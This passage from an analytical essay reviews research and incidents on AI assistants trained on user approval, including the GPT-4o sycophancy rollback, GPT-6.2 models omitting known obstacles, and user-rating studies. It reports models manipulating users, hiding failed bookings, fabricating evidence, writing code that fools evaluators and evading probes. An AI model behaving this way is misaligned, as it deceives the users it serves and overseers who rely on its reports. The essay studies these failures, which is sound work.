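The hopeful argument for continual correction depends on people noticing failures. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test to see whether standard checks would reveal the harm. The scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. General tests are unlikely to contain the specific cues that trigger the harmful replies.

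The team then added ordinary safety examples to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the training conversations and remove harmful ones, regardless of the user's rating. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale, removing conversations that scored above 2. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

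In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

In the therapy and politics settings, by contrast, the filter recognized and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. A filter can therefore screen individual conversations well and still leave a pattern in the remaining data that the model can learn.

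After training, the same kind of AI judge could detect the open encouragement in the therapy conversations, but it often missed the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings. It also had to look at conversations like those used in training, which a company can do but an outside evaluator without access to them would find much harder.

Reading the model's reasoning helped only to a limited extent. Williams and colleagues let a model from the therapy setting write private notes before replying, which it had not done in training. In these notes, the model almost always justified encouraging harm as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their own good, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim outright. The researchers don't treat the notes as proof of intent, because models' written reasoning doesn't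 always reflect what produces their answers.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Simulated users may be easier to fool than real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to recognize. They chose two tasks whose answers they could check independently, and compared models before and after reinforcement learning.

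For the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

The programming task had no large collection of human judgments to learn from. The team first watched students check programs, and the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded another 7-billion-parameter model for programs that passed the two easiest tests available. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with human evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves.

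Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to evaluate answers on the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

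| Task and source of the training score | Increase in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

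The models' correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was unearned. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

At these error rates, a larger panel of evaluators might help little. If evaluators made independent mistakes, equally often on every program, a majority of 11 would be wrong about 9% of the time before training and 39% of the time after it. On the reading task in the first row, the majority would be wrong 72% of the time after training, more often than a single evaluator.

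The trained models were better at making errors look right. In the reading task, the original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its error. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively chosen evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported its answer with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

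Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. In one case, the trained model's program fooled its evaluator despite passing only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58% but was easier to catch.

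Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The team also tried to detect wrong programs by probing, which looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at catching a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but probing did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF. Narayanan and Kapoor count access to a system's internals as an advantage for defenders, and they may yet be right if methods improve. But success in catching deliberately planted deception is weak evidence that a method will catch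 the kind that ordinary RLHF produces.

### How far these results reach

The simulated ratings are the weakest part of the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The researchers instructed a language model to reward certain harmful replies, so estimating how many real people would do the same requires data on how users actually rate such replies. The team responds that a small minority would be enough, and the 2% result supports this if those users' ratings are consistent and the model has clues to who they are.

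The team acknowledges that the advice setting is unrealistic because a user who tries something harmful always has a good experience. The booking setting is more realistic, since it assumes only that users dislike bad news and can't see what the assistant did. In most settings, the same small model played both the assistant and the users, so the assistant may have learned to exploit quirks of that model that people don't share.

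Wen and colleagues answer part of this objection, since real people made the final judgments and some of the training data came from ordinary preferences. But their evaluators had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would take most people far longer. Even before the models' extra training, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time. The team didn't test whether experts, or people with more time, would have been as easy to mislead.

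Williams and colleagues argue that these results probably understate what would happen with real users, because a model can adapt to a user it knows something about. That may be true of flattery and other tricks that work best on particular people. The argument is less convincing for factual errors, since someone asking about their own work may know more than a hired evaluator in a hurry, and may later find out whether the answer was right.

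The programming result depends on a weak score that developers could easily improve. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, but the model trained on only the two easiest. Where thorough tests are easy to produce, developers should use them. But much of an assistant's work, such as giving personal advice or summarizing a long report, has no equivalent set of tests.

It is also unclear how model size affects these results. Williams and colleagues found that training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, even though they had spent less effort tuning the training for those models. Today's leading assistants are far more capable and may be better at identifying which users will reward flattery, but their safety training may also be harder to undo. Experiments on small models cannot show which effect is larger.

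The experiments also provide no evidence that longer horizons make manipulation worse, although theory suggests they can. Optimizing over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. The team attributes this to unstable training, which is plausible.

### Omitted obstacles in GPT-6.2

Current models have shown something similar to the booking assistant's silence. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests the two new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

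OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' safety, has a section called "Blocker Deception". Its overview, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the obstacles that the models omitted as "known", so it is unlikely that the models had failed to notice them. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so the rate of omissions in tests may differ from the rate in ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

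Training on approval could explain the change, since a report that leaves out a problem may please whoever reads it. Automated grading that rewards work for looking finished could also explain it. So could brevity, since OpenAI says the new models need fewer output tokens, and shorter reports have less room to mention problems. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, but that is consistent with all three explanations.

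The evidence that approval training is a cause is much stronger in the laboratory. Williams and colleagues compared the same models before and after training on user ratings, and Wen and colleagues also compared theirs with models trained on correct answers. GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate one cause. OpenAI could test the explanation by training two copies of a model that differ only in how much user approval counts, then checking how often each reports a missing file.

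## What did the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 show?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had trained this version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Laboratory experiments can show that training on approval produces flattery, but this case also shows how a company noticed the problem and responded.

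### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's longer post on the episode, dated 2 May, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the next two days watching usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. To reduce the flattery, they changed the system prompt late that night, which is the set of standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

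Some of the flattery was comical. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was more worried that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

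### How the thumbs signal tipped the balance

OpenAI first explained the problem that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post of 2 May adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

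A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total score, the honest answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Now suppose memory of earlier conversations lets the model flatter each user more personally, and the gap in ratings grows to 0.7. The honest answer then trails by 0.025. With memory but no user ratings, the honest answer would still have led by 0.2, so a team that tested memory and the ratings separately would have approved both.

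OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update that week concluded more simply that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That conclusion fits the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but measuring how much of the flattery the thumbs signal caused would require retraining the model without it.

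### Why the checks before launch didn't stop it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No launch test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

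The expert testers who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the problem. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's post says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its post suggests. Either way, the company chose to rely on good metrics over a few people's impressions.

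Those numbers included results from the A/B test, in which users liked the model. The test was not much of an independent check on the new training signal, because both relied on user approval, which flattery tends to raise.

The A/B test also helped engineers select the model. They had narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Among these, users preferred the answers of the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. If several versions are equally useful but flatter people to different degrees, engineers who rely on a test like this will tend to pick the most flattering one.

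OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The daily return rate complicates that diagnosis, because it is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up and it also favoured HH. Users may return because the assistant is useful or because it always agrees with them.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. In a sample of conversations that OpenAI analysed after August 2025, 0.15% of users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if all of them had switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the approval rate would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points, and attached users seem more likely to press thumbs-up anyway. Broader evidence is in the section on how users rate harmful answers.

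### Did correction work?

On a favourable reading, continual correction worked as its supporters expect. People recognized the fault in ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI began to roll back the update three days after its full release. The company also published a fairly frank account of its mistakes.

A less favourable reading is that OpenAI was lucky the failure was so noticeable. The flattery was crude enough that people joked about it, and OpenAI's most vocal users complained publicly, outside the rating system that had favoured the update. A model that flattered people more skilfully might have earned the same ratings without attracting ridicule.

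The version OpenAI restored is some evidence for this. Known internally as GG, it dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Apart from changes to the system prompt, GG remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, more than three months after the rollback.

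OpenAI had received warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These people were delighted, so their ratings would probably not have revealed a problem. The company was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but the public learned about them from reporters and lawsuits rather than from ratings.

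GG is inconclusive, because OpenAI knew about the milder flattery and kept the version for other reasons. In terms of the hopeful argument's four premises, people noticed the failure, but the repair was delayed. Still, public ridicule got HH withdrawn in days, while a less embarrassing version of the same fault lasted through the summer.

Thumbs ratings from 24 to 28 April would help distinguish the two readings, but neither of OpenAI's posts gives them. If ratings fell as more people used HH, the rating channel was starting to correct itself and the small A/B test had missed this. If they stayed high while complaints grew, correction depended on people outside the rating channel. OpenAI could also show consenting users several versions that flatter to different degrees, and record the mildest one that they complain about or mark down. If ratings kept rising well past the point where independent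 judges found the answers dishonest, user feedback alone would not have caught a subtler HH.

### What OpenAI changed and measured

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. In April, the company had no agreed way for a tester's unease to outweigh good metrics, and these changes address that mistake.

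OpenAI kept using the commercial measure that had favoured HH. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, the company says it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

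Later models flattered people less, at least by OpenAI's measurements. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores, where lower is better, on messages resembling real use. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

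OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. This was a sensible fix, but the score was another proxy. If the tests used the same kind of score, GPT-5 may have improved partly by learning to avoid what the grader recognizes as flattery. The results on real traffic make it less likely that the model had merely learned the test questions, but they would not reveal flattery that the grader misses.

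Outside reviewers mostly judged GPT-5 favourably. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the sycophancy of GPT-5's fast model "still isn't great". According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which cut the share of answers that fell short of its standards in mental health conversations by 65–80%.

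By 2026, OpenAI was testing for emotional reliance as well as flattery. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at discouraging this reliance among users under 18, on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. The company had also begun to require alignment tests before its own staff could use such models. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when it left ChatGPT in February 2026.

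### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default and most users lost access to the old model. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. It did so, although a petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

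In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users mourned it as a friend, while others had built a business around its style and lost access to the model without notice.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the protests, covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined, and a post could count towards two categories. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes.

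| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11% |

These studies describe committed protesters. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, at an average of almost ten posts each. Most ChatGPT users said nothing, so the percentages don't measure how common attachment was among all users.

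### Shaped correctors or a legitimate preference?

The worrying interpretation is that GPT-4o's behavior led users to oppose its replacement. OpenAI had trained it partly to please people, some of them became attached to it, and they demanded it back when OpenAI tried to replace it with a less flattering model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, Newgas agrees that OpenAI reduced sycophancy and that users complained and asked for the old model back, but he blames much of the trouble on a botched launch.

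Users had many reasons to complain about that launch. Mowshowitz lists the removal of older models without warning, severe temporary usage limits, an off-putting default personality and a faulty router, the software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers. Lai found language about users' rights in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of other posts, while language about grief and companionship did not differ significantly between the two groups. People would have had reason to object to losing any tool they paid for without notice, even one they had no emotional attachment to.

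Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't prove that the model changed what they wanted either. People who already wanted a warm, talkative assistant may have liked it most and missed it most. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare people with different exposure to the model. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a double-blind test. Repeating this test with long-term GPT-4o users and with newcomers would show whether people familiar with GPT-4o are more likely to prefer it. A/B tests normally assign versions at random, so OpenAI could go further and check whether users given a more flattering version were later more likely to return to GPT-4o.

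Whatever its origin, the preference influenced later models. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum). OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is harmless if those users wanted warmth and OpenAI can supply it without flattery, but more troubling if they missed being told they were right.

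The influence had limits, because OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users chose it each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, since only paying subscribers could easily choose it, but it does suggest that most people moved on. The protests are weak evidence that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, but much better evidence that attached users can slow a correction, since the model stayed in ChatGPT for six months after OpenAI first tried to remove it.

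### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. California's attorney general filed another suit in November, according to Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

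OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and the version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026. All the incidents in the complaints may predate that version, though the states say it is far from clear that the current product is less dangerous. Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections for teenagers did not work as intended.

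The two sides also disagree about who is at risk. Altman has said that serious problems affect a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states. Attorneys general wrote in a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General, that sycophantic and delusional outputs have also harmed people with no prior vulnerability. If they are right, better detection of fragile users would still leave other users at risk.

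The states still have to prove their claims, and they sued almost 18 months after the rollback. But attorneys general don't depend on users' ratings of ChatGPT to decide whether it harmed someone. If the cases reach discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, the states could ask for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the last week of April 2025.

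## Do users give higher ratings to answers that harm them?

OpenAI's posts about the GPT-4o rollback left out the ratings users gave that week, but other researchers have measured how people rate assistants that take their side. On average, people rate these assistants more highly, both in experiments and in ordinary use. The evidence that answers like these harm people is weaker, and much of it depends on what researchers compare the answers with.

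Few people would say they want flattery. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), truthfulness is one of the traits people mention most often when asked what they want from AI.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. The team first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. For general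 advice and harmful acts, most answers took no explicit position, and these rates exclude them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the person they were playing. Each read one AI reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 people. The table shows how people who got sycophantic replies differed from the others, in points on a seven-point scale.

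| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

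People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality in the two original experiments, and up to 15% higher across all three. They also said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic AI with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People trusted replies less when they were labelled as AI-written, but those replies influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

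In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This compared approval with condemnation, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being told off. Criticism may also have made people more willing to apologize than they would have been without any advice. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more in the right.

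Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by using a second AI step to remove validating language from a chatbot's replies. In one of their studies, 500 people talked briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of the same model, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

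People therefore still prefer sycophantic AI when the alternative is neutral, but the evidence of harm is less clear. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI, rather than a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's team measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that part of the harm found in the earlier experiments came from comparing sycophancy with harsh criticism.

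### How users rate real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. They used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk. An assistant might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It might distort the user's value judgments if the user lets it decide what is right or wrong. Or it might distort the user's actions, for example by scripting a message to a partner that does not reflect what the user values.

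Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest. About 8% of them showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

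These numbers measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

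Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own.

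The obvious explanation is that people mark down only the harm they notice. Someone who gets blocked after sending an ex-partner a message Claude wrote knows that something went wrong. But someone Claude has wrongly convinced that their family is spying on them thinks they have learned something important, and may be grateful. They can't see that the belief is false while they still hold it, so ratings are especially bad at catching this kind of harm.

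The thumbs data fit this explanation but don't establish it, partly because of how the researchers identified harm. As they point out, the signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included expressions of regret, so low ratings are expected. Similarly, the signs of false beliefs included users thanking Claude or telling it "you've opened my eyes", and people who write such things are likely to press thumbs-up. The higher ratings for conversations that only had the potential for harm are better evidence, because the researchers could classify those conversations without the user expressing regret or gratitude.

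Even that result is only a correlation. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who confide in Claude may give higher ratings in general. The pattern held across topics, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The sample also excludes everyone who didn't leave a rating, and Anthropic thinks it probably over-represents both very good and very bad conversations.

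If the explanation is right, the effect on training depends on how many people notice the harm before they rate the answer. Suppose users who don't notice the harm rate a harmful answer 0.1 higher than a harmless one, and users who do notice rate it 0.5 lower. The harmful answer gets the higher average rating if fewer than one in six users notice the harm. Most people who rate an answer do so before acting on it, so even harm that later becomes obvious may not show up in the ratings.

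### Do preference models favour these answers?

Developers don't usually train assistants directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so any preference users have for harmful answers may not affect the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (also called a reward model) that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Picking from more replies is a stronger form of optimization, so if the preference model favoured harmful replies, their share among those picked should have risen as the number of replies grew. The share hardly changed.

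The preference model did not show the strong preference for harmful replies that users' raw thumbs ratings suggest, which is somewhat reassuring. But optimizing against it left harmful replies about as common as before, even though a second selector that avoided them whenever it could showed that better options were often available.

The test provides less evidence about serious harm, because some of the "harmful" replies were mild. In one example, a user with a work deadline hadn't eaten by 1pm and asked the assistant to decide what they should do. Both replies told them to eat first. One gave firm instructions and scored 0.838, while the other left the decision to the user and scored −0.139. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would mean raters prefer the firm reply about 73% of the time.

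It's hard to see that as a failure, since the user had asked for a decision. The researchers suggest that high ratings for such answers might partly reflect a real desire to defer to someone else. An overall result near zero could also come from two opposite tendencies cancelling out, if the preference model scores firm advice higher for questions about lunch but caution higher for delusions. Testing only severe cases would show whether this happens.

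### When people notice the flattery

People don't always like flattery. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment with 224 people in which the AI was either complimentary or neutral, and either agreed with the user's opinion or did not. Agreeing with users made the complimentary AI seem less authentic and lowered their trust, but agreement from the neutral AI seemed authentic and raised their trust.

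Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. Sycophancy raised people's belief in the AI's integrity less when the replies were warm and chatty than when they sounded like a machine. But tone had no detectable effect on quality ratings or on how much the replies influenced people's view of the conflict.

This helps explain why users mocked the GPT-4o update, and suggests that ratings can correct obvious flattery but miss subtler agreement. Users who notice flattery may also fail to notice harm. For example, a person may find an assistant's compliments insincere and still follow its bad advice.

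A more direct test would be to ask participants for a second rating after telling them how their chatbot had been set up. This would be fairly easy, since Cheng's team already told participants after the live chat whether their chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree with them. If ratings of the sycophantic chatbot fell sharply, that would show that people had approved of it because they did not realize what it was doing. If ratings barely moved, people might simply like having someone on their side.

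### Does the appeal last?

All the experiments described so far involved short interactions. If people grew tired of flattery, collecting ratings over a longer period might fix the problem.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this for companion-like behaviour. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one of five versions, from very cold to very warm, every weekday for four weeks.

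In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. The moderately warm version appealed to them most, ahead of the warmest. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

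The appeal of a chatbot's agreement may fade less over time than the appeal of its warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so they differed mainly in whether they affirmed the user's views. People consistently rated conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks.

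The trial found some evidence of harm, but the effects were small. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. These users rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. The researchers had planned to treat that measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. They chose topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, but found no significant effect on intellectual humility, on whether people rated themselves as better than average, on time spent with others or on emotional well-being.

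People's opinions of an assistant can also change because they have used it for longer. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to talk with an AI about relationships for five days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them changed mainly because of repeated use, rather than because of whether it personalized its advice. Developers who follow the same users over time could therefore mistake the effects of familiarity for improvements in the assistant.

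### Self-reports and behaviour

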